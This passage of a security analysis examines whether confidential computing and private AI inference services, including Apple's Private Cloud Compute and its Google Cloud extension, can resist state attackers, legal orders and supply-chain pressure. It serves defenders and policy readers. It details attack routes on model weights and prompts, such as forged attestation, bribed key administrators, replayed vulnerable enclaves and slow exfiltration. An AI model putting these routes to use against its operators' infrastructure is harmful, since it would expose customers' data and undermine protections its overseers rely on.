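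The calculation also depends on how many nodes can decrypt each request. Apple encrypts each one for "a subset" of nodes, but its design post doesn't give the subset's size. The size makes no difference to an attacker who has only the ten nodes, because a node can't decrypt a request it never receives. It matters if the attacker also controls the data centre's network and can copy all the traffic to the captured nodes. The chance of reading at least one of the negotiator's requests is then 1 − 0.999^(1000*k), where *k* is the number of nodes able to decrypt each request. If *k* is 10, that chance is more than 99.99%, and the attacker would read ten requests on average. Reading half of her requests would take about 670 nodes, down from 5,000.

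Newer features may change the odds again. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' published documents, captured the contents list of Apple's PCC security guide after an update in July 2026. The list includes an agent that coordinates tools across several nodes, and each extra node that sees the negotiator's text gives the attacker another chance to read it. It also includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a connection open and carries some information from one request to the next. If a single node serves each conversation, the attacker will catch messages in groups. Suppose the negotiator's 1,000 messages form 50 conversations of 20. The attacker then has only a 5% chance of catching any, but success yields 20 consecutive messages. The average is still one message, although an attacker would probably prefer one whole conversation to 20 unrelated messages.

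An attacker could improve these odds by taking over the load balancer and making it favour the captured nodes. It would have to favour them for everyone, since the attacker can't tell which requests are the negotiator's, and Apple says that outsiders can check the load balancer's choices statistically. In a sample of a million choices, an ordinary node in a fleet of 10,000 would appear about 100 times, while a captured node chosen ten times as often would appear about 1,000 times. That difference would be hard to miss, even allowing for some variation because Apple picks nodes partly by how ready they are.

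Trail of Bits objects that someone with this much control could also falsify the statistics, unless the auditors collect them from the network itself. The company considered an attack that combines control of the load balancer with a side channel that leaks users' identities. It judged the cost prohibitive for attackers other than nation states, so cost doesn't rule out the attackers this report considers.

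### The public record of PCC's software

PCC's list of acceptable measurements is a transparency log, a public record that Apple can add to but can't alter without being noticed. Apple enters the measurements of every production release, and users' devices won't send data to a node whose measurements aren't in the log.

A typical log of this kind hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash is left. Changing or deleting any old entry changes the root. Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the current log still contains every entry from that time. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. If Apple showed one version of the log to the public and another to the negotiator's phone, anyone who compared the two roots could see that they differed.

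PCC's public software log makes it hard to build a special version for spying, whether a state gets it through an intrusion or a legal order. Apple would have to sign that version and record its fingerprint permanently in the log before any phone would accept it. However, the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. A doctored release could therefore run for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although Apple couldn't later hide that it had existed.

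Apple gives outside researchers more to work with than most cloud providers do. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the node software, with only minor changes, on an ordinary Mac. Apple also provides tools for checking the log, the source code of some important components, and rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

Researchers still can't rebuild the software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) from its source. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source alternative, points out that Apple publishes only part of the source and the build process. A state that had broken into Apple's build system could add a backdoor to the finished program while the source code stayed clean. If the build were reproducible, researchers could compile the source themselves and see at once that the result didn't match Apple's program.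 Without that check, they would have to find the backdoor by reverse-engineering the program. According to *OpenPcc*, Google's and Anthropic's designs for private inference give outsiders neither programs nor source code to inspect.

Dittmar and colleagues show why it matters what the finished programs do, since a reader of Apple's documentation and source code would have got three points wrong. Apple's devices followed the published protocol, but its servers were laxer about tokens. The researchers could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. They could combine tokens from two different Macs, although the documentation says that PCC checks that they belong together. The nodes also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code, apparently because Apple hadn't switched it on. None of this exposes anyone's prompts, and the main effect is to make it easier to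 overuse a free service.

The virtual research environment exposed a more serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a researcher at the security company Sentry, describes a bug in the first program that runs when a PCC node starts. The program unpacks the node's software without checking where each file will land, so a malicious archive could place files outside its own folder, with full system privileges, before the node's normal services started. The researcher used this to change the logging settings and send the node's records to an outside server.

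The exposed records held metadata such as the app in use, the length of the prompt and the time taken to answer it, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The same report says attestation covered the installed software but not the settings files that could change how that software behaved, so a tampered node looked identical to a clean one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, says the attacker would need "a privileged network position". State groups have held such positions in other companies' networks for months or years.

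Apple fixed the bug and paid the researcher $150,000. The tests never touched Apple's real servers. Supporters of PCC can fairly say that its openness worked, because an outsider used Apple's own tools to find the flaw and then reported it, although a state can use the same tools and keep what it finds secret.

### The move to Google's data centres

Apple runs the service on its own hardware and also certifies that the servers are genuine. *OpenPcc* regards this as a basic weakness, and Trail of Bits raised it in 2024, noting that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If a state could get Apple's certificate authority to approve false nodes, users' phones would trust them.

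Apple makes this difficult by keeping the certificate authority offline and requiring several people to approve each session. Before a node gets a certificate, it must pass five checks, one of which compares its software with the transparency log. The auditor concluded that these controls worked effectively in the year to April 2026. The audit didn't cover physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the nodes, and it lists persistent, well-resourced attackers among the threats such controls may not stop.

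In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, where it cannot rely on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and that Titan helps verify the hardware and the start-up process. Apple keeps the same five requirements and still decides which software its devices will trust.

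The biggest change is that Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, behind the attestation of any component that could leak user data. The thief who passed all of the law firm's checks with one stolen Intel key would fail here without a second vendor's signature. If each vendor's chain had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing that year would be 1 in 10,000.

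The failures may well be related. The chips sit in the same machine, so someone with physical access could attack both, for example by placing an interposer between a processor and its memory. One government might also be able to put legal pressure on both vendors. Two roots help most against someone who has stolen a key from one vendor's product but has no access to Google's buildings.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, similar to its software log. Without it, an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key in a private laboratory and use the key to pose as a cloud provider. If Apple's software rejects machines that aren't in the ledger, the attacker needs a key from a listed machine inside one of Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) says no other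 cloud customer tracks its provider's hardware so closely. But the ledger can't show whether someone has tampered with a machine since Apple listed it.

A third measure limits what an attacker gains from a bug in the software that handles prompts. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who took over the inference software could read the prompts passing through it, but shouldn't be able to copy the keys and use them to pose as the node later. Apple also restarts the shared inference software often, so the attacker would have to keep breaking in.

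Unlike ordinary confidential computing, Apple's design doesn't rely on the TEE alone to keep a hostile host out, partly because of side channels. Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the software that outsiders can inspect and nobody can log in to. Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. A group such as UNC3886, which hid in its victims' hypervisors, would have to alter the host without the checks detecting it, and would then still have to get past the TEE.

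Not all of this was in place when the service launched. Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer, but it didn't list what was missing. In July, InfoQ reported that Apple and Google had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions the service uses, and that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide and more details for researchers later in the year. ConductAtlas recorded headings from an update to the guide that month, and none of them mentions Google Cloud. Trail of Bits, Dittmar and colleagues, and the researcher at Sentry all studied the version of PCC built for Apple's own chips, so the evidence for the Google version comes almost entirely from the companies that built it.

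## The case that confidential computing is one layer among several

Apple surrounds the TEE with other defences in its Google Cloud design. Many specialists in protecting AI models think any service facing a state attacker must do the same and go much further. They think confidential computing stops many attackers, such as rogue administrators and intruders on the host, but can't stop the strongest states by itself. Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra on real products, describes confidential computing as a technology to use "as part of a security system". These specialists mostly aim to protect model weights, so the other layers they recommend may do less to protect prompts.

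### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of this work uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should be able to stop.

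| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
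| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

State attackers can belong to either of the top two classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. A law firm that uses private inference is therefore far more likely to face a $10 million SL4-class operation than a $1 billion SL5-class one.

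RAND's budgets for attackers may already be out of date. In late 2026 an AI model broke into a hardened simulated network for about $50, so a criminal group may soon be able to carry out operations that RAND thought only states could afford.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL4, the owner isolates the storage that holds the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and keeps four independent layers of defence. Confidential computing first appears at this level, qualified by "when available". At SL5, the owner must have eight independent layers and, except for production use, keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. SL5 also calls for formal verification of key hardware, meaning a mathematical proof that a component behaves as designed.

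Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top class of attacker. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it "not production-ready" in mid-2024.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three conditions that RAND sets for using a TEE at these levels:

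- The TEE must include protections against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, so that it can't leak the weights.

Commercial products do not meet the first condition. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. By RAND's conditions, then, the confidential computing that SL4 calls for is not yet available, even though cloud providers sell products under that name.

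The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an attacker can combine approved operations. RAND gives the example of a program that reads one weight at a time. Each use reveals almost nothing, but someone who runs it often enough gets the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

### Plans for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Nevo, who co-wrote that report, has since proposed a national programme to get there in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, puts model weights in "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated networks, each in a single building, that run only tested and signed code.

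The draft is meant mainly for a company that uses AI to automate its own research. Its network has no outside connections or publicly accessible parts, so a service like OpenAI's Private Inference couldn't run on it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) comes closer to private inference. It proposes SL5 sites that only run trained models. These sites divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. RAND now says that such sites "can be built today with proven technologies". They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet tested the idea against an attacker.

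### How much a limit on output would help

A limit on output can still protect the weights after a TEE has failed. RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers run their own code but sends out only 400 KB an hour. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. RAND advises assuming 4 bits even if the original is more precise, because a thief could copy a coarser version that still works well. At 400 KB an hour, copying 500 GB would take more than 140 years.

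A public service has to send out far more than that. If it produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, and all of them cross one boundary, the limit has to allow 4 MB a second. A thief using all of that capacity could carry out the whole model in 35 hours, but customers would notice if their answers stopped for that long. A thief who used only 1% of it would need about 145 days, which is less than the 393 days that the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed on average.

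Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes the model is much larger than the output the service needs to send, and they say other controls are necessary where it isn't. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they burden legitimate users.

The limit on outbound data does almost nothing to protect prompts, because they are so small. A 50-page contract is about 150 KB of plain text, so even at 400 KB an hour it could leave in under half an hour. Isolated networks have a similar drawback, since customers' prompts have to come in from outside. Protecting prompts therefore depends more on the TEE and on measures like Apple's that hide who sent each request.

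### Anthropic and Pattern Labs on confidential inference

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) wrote *Confidential Inference Systems* with Anthropic in June 2025. The paper distinguishes data confidentiality, which keeps prompts and answers from everyone except the user and the model, from model confidentiality, which keeps the weights from everyone except their owner. A provider may pursue either or both.

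A service that uses confidential computing can protect the model's weights without protecting the customer's data, or the reverse. If the cloud provider decrypts a law firm's contract before passing it to a TEE, the weights may be safe from the provider while the contract is not. Customers therefore still have to ask which of the two a service protects.

The paper describes two ways to extend a TEE to an accelerator, meaning a GPU or another chip built for AI. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. If the accelerator holds the decryption key, the CPU only forwards ciphertext and doesn't need a TEE. Otherwise, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, as in the example of the law firm's contract sent to an NVIDIA GPU.

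In the second approach, the accelerator has no TEE of its own, and the system attaches it to the CPU's TEE. Hardware rules may allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the designers may treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. Data then travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight".

The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that can shut out the host by themselves. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't fully meet that requirement, because they depend on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. Some other chips that AI companies use are further behind. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when it was written. The post also notes that Anthropic runs its models on Google, Amazon and NVIDIA chips, and that weights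 are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them.

The links between accelerators were outside the paper's scope, but chip makers have made progress in securing them. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### Attacks that never touch the TEE

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks, such as a hardware flaw, a part tampered with before delivery, or a stolen attestation key, come with the components. Introduced risks come from mistakes in building the service, and they can undo the protection even if every component is sound.

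The easiest place for a model's owner to keep the key to its weights is the cloud provider's key-management service, with a policy that releases the key only to an attested TEE. An attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can add themselves to the policy and decrypt the weights. State groups have often stolen credentials for such accounts.

The owner could run the key service on its own machines instead, but would then have to protect it and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require a third option, running the key service inside the TEE. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the TEE holding the key may have to stay on all the time. The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline for especially risky models until a server needs to load the weights.

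A retired version of the software can be just as useful to an attacker. Suppose engineers replace the program inside the TEE because it has a serious bug, but nobody removes the old program's measurement from the key broker's list. An attacker on the host can start the old program in a genuine TEE, pass attestation, exploit the bug and obtain the key. The paper calls this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also warns about verifiers that still accept old, vulnerable code. Removing the old measurement is simple, but Microsoft failed at a similar task when it left its 2016 signing key active.

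A state could also steal the encrypted weights and keep them until it obtains the key or can break the encryption. This threat is probably more serious for recorded prompts, because weights lose value as newer models appear, while a diplomatic secret can remain sensitive for decades.

The paper says everyone involved must be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE and confirm that the finished program matches it. According to *OpenPcc*, Anthropic's own design doesn't allow this.

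The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* calls encrypting weights in this way an important step for companies aiming at SL5, because a thief would have to break the same protections that secure users' prompts. It cites *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an Anthropic report with Pattern Labs that appears to be the June 2025 work under another name. Sharing the protection is convenient for the provider, but one flaw in the TEE could then expose both the prompts and the weights.

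### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* supports the case for layers in the words of a company that sells confidential computing. It says that the technology stops a host administrator from reading a virtual machine's memory, an attacker from copying unencrypted weights off a disk, and anyone from extracting keys from ordinary secret stores or attaching standard debugging tools. It then lists what the technology does not stop:

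- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine
- an application that logs prompts
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels
- physical attack.

The platform's operator can also still switch the service off.

A state's intelligence service could exploit the fourth exclusion without technical skill by bribing or threatening one administrator who controls the list of acceptable measurements. That administrator can add the measurement of a program that copies out the weights. The key broker will then release the key to that program, and every signature will be valid.

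Shorter descriptions omit these limits. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that even administrators with full system privileges cannot access the data or models in the TEE. That is consistent with the list of exclusions only if the administrators work through software and never open the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to available products, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which NVIDIA does not promise.

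### Which of the other layers exist

If confidential computing is one layer, the other layers have to cover what NVIDIA excludes. RAND, Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the SL5 Task Force propose defences for each exclusion, but some are much closer to working than others.

| Exclusion | Layer meant to cover it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious image | Source audits and reproducible builds | Methods exist, but not all providers open their code |
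| Vulnerable inference code | Minimal software, testing before signing, a team that hunts for flaws | Described, with no measure of how much is enough |
| Logging of prompts | Audits of where prompts go | An optional requirement in the Anthropic paper |
| Compromised key administrator | Keys made inside the TEE, approval by two people | Specified, but hard to build |
| Side channels | Shielded rooms, added noise and delays | Rooms specified; hardened chips still need research |
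| Physical attack | Guarded rooms, tamper-resistant chips | Rooms specified; chips fall short |

The rooms are the most fully specified layer, because Thiergart and colleagues borrow from US government rules for places that handle secret intelligence. A builder could price most of the requirements today. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell with radio shielding and no windows. People enter through interlocking doors, and two cleared staff must be present at all times.

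Nobody can yet buy chips with the tamper protection that the draft standard calls for around the cores and memory where data is unencrypted. The standard warns that such features take years to develop, and its *Open Questions* include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardening AI chips against side channels as one of the critical areas that research has neglected.

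The layer of trusted staff is also uncertain. The draft has five levels of vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. The whole document is still at version 0.1. Customers may also have more than one standard to choose from. The agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework.

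Customers can't add most of these layers themselves. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services, 50 of them about defences. Customers would need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against the provider. Researchers had also tested defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they had tested attacks. The law firm can refuse to use a service without enough layers, but it has little evidence for judging how well they work.

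### When the exclusions outnumber the protections

NVIDIA's list of exclusions is longer than its list of protections. Because the product doesn't cover bugs, bribed staff, side channels or anyone who can open the case, a critic could argue that it offers little protection against a state.

But the length of the lists is a poor guide, because attackers use some methods much more than others. The BRICKSTORM intruders and UNC3886 relied on taking over management servers and hypervisors, and confidential computing is designed to protect against such takeovers. It would have forced those groups to find another way in, which takes time and increases the risk of discovery.

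The critic has a better argument about what the strongest states would do next. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). For the second-strongest class of attackers, breaking physical hardware security scored 2 and bribery scored 4. For the strongest class, the scores were 3 and 5. Finding a less secure copy of the data scored 5 for both classes. So a state that wants a model's weights would usually do better to bypass the TEE, for example by finding another copy on a researcher's server. The cloud may hold no second copy of a prompt, though the law firm's own computers still hold the contract.

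These scores are averages of opinions that differed most about the strongest attackers. They also date from before researchers extracted attestation keys from servers in 2025, so the hardware scores may now be too low.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's description of the threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, also supports the critic's case. It says the technology should make access to a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", but whether an attack is viable depends on the attacker's budget. RAND adds that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the attack did.

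Adding layers helps only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. A single stolen CPU attestation key can defeat both the law firm's check of the server and the key broker's check, so the two are not independent layers. A provider that claims four or eight independent layers should be able to say which of them would still hold if that key leaked.

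## The case that a state can use legal orders and suppliers instead

The sceptics' strongest point is that a government may not have to steal an attestation key if it can order the chip maker to hand one over. Confidential computing lets customers stop trusting the cloud operator, but they must then trust the chip maker to guard its keys and the firmware's signer to keep backdoors out. In the sceptics' view, this only moves the trust to a handful of large companies that obey court orders.

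### Where the trust goes

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sorts attackers into four groups: other customers on the same machine, rogue administrators, people with physical access, and the chip maker or someone in its supply chain. The fourth group includes anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers, and ANSSI notes that confidential computing isn't claimed to stop this group. A customer can avoid trusting the cloud provider only if the provider isn't colluding with the chip maker. A government can force them to collude by serving legal orders on both.

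ANSSI also says that confidential computing alone can't satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the part of France's security standard for cloud providers that deals with protection from non-European law. So ANSSI doesn't consider encrypted memory on an American company's servers enough protection against American legal orders.

Customers have few ways to check the companies they now depend on. Census Labs, a security company, examined attestation on early Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The main checks worked as expected, but they relied on firmware that outsiders couldn't verify and on signatures that concentrate trust in the vendors. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't guarantee that a TEE has no backdoor. According to ANSSI, by October 2025 none of the main platforms had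 been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing security products.

### Two orders served together

A 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a specific attack based on this complaint. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The attack needs two legal orders. The first goes to the cloud operator, which controls the hypervisor, the firmware updates, the network and the channels that carry data into and out of the TEE. The second requires Intel or AMD to hand over the signing keys of particular machines.

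In the law firm's case, the first order would make the operator redirect the firm's connection to an intelligence agency's server. The second would give the agency a key to sign a forged quote, which would pass the firm's checks as the thief's did.

An attestation key can't decrypt anything, so the Ritual author isn't quite right to say that the result gives one party both the encrypted data and the encryption key. Like a wiretap, the two orders expose only what the firm sends afterwards.

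The first order may be enough by itself, although the author says that neither is. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains that Google manages and signs the firmware that starts each confidential virtual machine. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sardar (2025) reports that outsiders can read and rebuild the equivalent firmware at AWS, but not at Microsoft or Google. An operator under orders could sign a doctored version, and a client that accepts anything the operator signs would accept it. Later in the same post, the Ritual author also writes that Google could "easily backdoor any TEE" through its boot firmware. The host also gives the virtual machine some inputs that attestation may not cover.

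### Whether chip makers keep usable keys

The second order depends on Intel and AMD retaining root key material for every CPU. The Ritual author thinks they "almost certainly" do, because they need it to provision the chips, but calls this speculative and cites no case of a government asking for such a key.

A company that provisions a chip doesn't necessarily have a copy of the chip's secret. It needs only the public half of a key to certify it, so the chip could generate its own secret in the factory and never reveal it. If the company put the secret in from outside, it could delete its copy afterwards.

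Security updates give a better reason to suspect that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' secrets. Each key they certify depends partly on the chip's firmware version, so an update changes the key, and the maker can certify the new one without handling the chip again. This is easiest if the maker has kept a copy of the secret used to derive both the old and new keys. Even so, that copy might be in an offline vault designed to prevent anyone from exporting it.

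But a government may not need a retained key. It could generate a key pair on its own computer and order Intel to certify that the pair belongs to a genuine, fully patched machine. Clients that accept any genuine Intel machine would then accept the government's computer. The argument then depends only on whether the law lets a government force a chip maker to sign something false.

### What American orders can reach

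Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI are all American companies, so American law matters most. The Ritual author gives the example of a national security letter, a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval and that comes with a gag order. These letters are routine. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports 8,865 to 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A letter can contain several requests, and the requests totaled 29,203 to 37,267 a year.

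However, ODNI lists only four kinds of records that the FBI seeks with these letters:

- telephone and electronic communication records, such as who contacted whom
- identifying information held by credit agencies
- full credit reports, in counterterrorism cases only
- financial records.

The list includes neither signing keys nor the text of prompts, so the suggestion that a letter could compel a chip maker to disclose its keys looks wrong. At most, the FBI might use a letter to learn when the law firm used an AI service.

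The business records provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) once looked more suitable, because it let the government ask a secret court to order the handover of "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, which could conceivably include a key. That version expired in March 2020 except for older investigations and offences, and for anything newer the provision covers only transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The court issued three business records orders in 2025.

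A foreigner who uses an American AI service, such as a trade negotiator, has much more to fear from Section 702 of FISA than from a national security letter. Section 702 allows US agencies to collect the communications of non-Americans abroad, with compelled help from American companies. ODNI estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The published figures don't show whether any company had to weaken a TEE to comply.

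An American company might have grounds to refuse an order to certify a false machine as genuine. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that requiring providers to write decryption tools is likely to be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. An order to certify a false machine seems closer to that than to a demand for records, because the company would have to sign a false statement. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree, especially one sitting in secret.

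### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has already used its legal powers against a system designed to keep its provider from reading customers' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts, including backups, on users' devices, so Apple can't read the contents even when it receives a lawful request. The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK in February 2025, as Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) recounts.

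For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed it on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges rejected the argument that merely confirming the notice would harm national security.

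*Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then the government had lost an earlier round in 2025 and narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and that Apple had challenged the demand again. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have pursued their own case since March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The tribunal hasn't yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says that this hearing is expected in the first half of 2027 and that the notice's contents remain unpublished.

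A government could make the same demand of a private inference service. Apple responded by openly withdrawing the feature, so British users knew they had lost the protection. A company that complied quietly would have left them with no warning, since the government wouldn't confirm that it had made a demand.

The iCloud precedent applies less well to private inference in one respect. An iCloud backup may sit on a server for years, so a company that regains access can hand over old data, while a private inference service that deletes each prompt after answering has none. The government would have to demand a change to the running system, and attestation is designed to reveal such changes.

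### Governments without jurisdiction

The Chinese groups behind Storm-0558 and BRICKSTORM can't serve Intel with a legal order. A foreign government has to steal the key, bribe someone who can use it, or pressure a supplier within its borders. ANSSI counts chip foundries and equipment makers among the suppliers an attacker might use.

A state can also pressure a company's local staff. Dionna Glaze worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025. In *Move fast, make shit*, a post she wrote on her blog deeglaze while at Google, she mentions that colleagues in Russia were "compelled at gunpoint". A company is therefore vulnerable wherever it has employees or servers, not only where it is headquartered.

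Spreading a service over many countries makes this worse if every operator holds the same secret. Suppose a service has operators in ten countries, and each government has an independent 5% chance of compelling its local operator in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The Ritual author recommends avoiding this by splitting the data so that no operator has all of it, though this is considerably slower. Private inference has a faster option because only one site needs to process each prompt. A customer who can choose the site's country faces only the 5% risk there, plus the risk of orders to the provider and the chip maker in their home countries.

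The same service can therefore offer very different protection to two customers. Most of the argument about legal orders doesn't apply to an American law firm worried about Chinese spies, but it does apply to a French ministry worried about the US government.

### Glaze's reply

Glaze agrees that no TEE is unbreakable, but thinks people have misunderstood the technology's purpose. In a comment quoted by the Ritual author, she says it is for making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". On her blog, she describes it as a way to make hosts unable to comply with "blind subpoenas". She doesn't expect a cloud company to attack its customers by choice, because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

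She is probably right about routine demands. The FBI can send about 10,000 letters a year because a company can answer each one by looking up records. If reading one customer's prompts meant writing, testing and signing a special version of the firmware, no agency could make 10,000 such demands a year. More people would also know about each demand, which would make a leak more likely.

The argument is much weaker for a single target that a government badly wants. Glaze herself discusses an attack in which someone extracts the secrets from one machine and the cloud provider sends the target's work there. She says confidential computing makes this harder but "doesn't stop a motivated, skilled, and well-funded attacker". Much of the work is also needed only once, because a chip maker that had set up a procedure for certifying one false machine could certify a second with very little effort.

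Her point about whistleblowers also depends on the country. The Ritual author notes that the economic argument assumes a particular legal and business system, and may not hold for a server elsewhere. An employee who could expose a secret order in California might go to prison for it in another country, or find no newspaper willing to print the story.

### Whether public logs would expose a special build

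Glaze also wants hosts to make any compelled change visible. She says a host should sign all its software, so that a version made for one customer stands out. It should publish each signed program at least two weeks before using it, so that researchers have time to compare it with the previous version. It should also publish the source code. She argues that a non-authoritarian government can't force a company to publish false statements, so an audit of the source could catch a backdoor. If a government insisted on a backdoor for everyone, she suggests, the host could make its service so bad that customers would notice.

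A transparency log would help with some kinds of order much more than others.

| What the government orders | What the software log shows | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Run a build that isn't in the log | Nothing | The client, which refuses to connect |
| Log a special build for a few servers | An extra entry | Anyone who compares the log with announced releases |
| Hide a flaw in the build for all users | An ordinary entry | Researchers who take the program apart |
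| Certify a false machine | Nothing, because the machine claims to run an approved build | Someone with a list of the genuine machines |
| Change the client so that it skips the checks | Nothing, unless the log covers client software | Researchers who examine the client |

A log is most useful against a special build for one customer, which is also what an agency would most want. A flaw in everyone's build is harder to detect and may look like an honest mistake. Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold source code temporarily. As Glaze acknowledges, they often agree to hold back a security fix until a set date, so missing source code wouldn't prove that anything was wrong.

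Sudden firmware changes can also be innocent. In *Transparency has value*, Glaze notes that a cloud provider can restart a customer's confidential virtual machine with different, properly signed firmware without announcing it. In 2023, providers had to update affected machines quickly because of a flaw known as BlackLotus. An agency could pass off doctored firmware as a similar emergency fix.

The false machine is the most serious gap because it completely defeats the software log. Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware could expose it, but a service that logs only its software has no hardware record to check the machine against.

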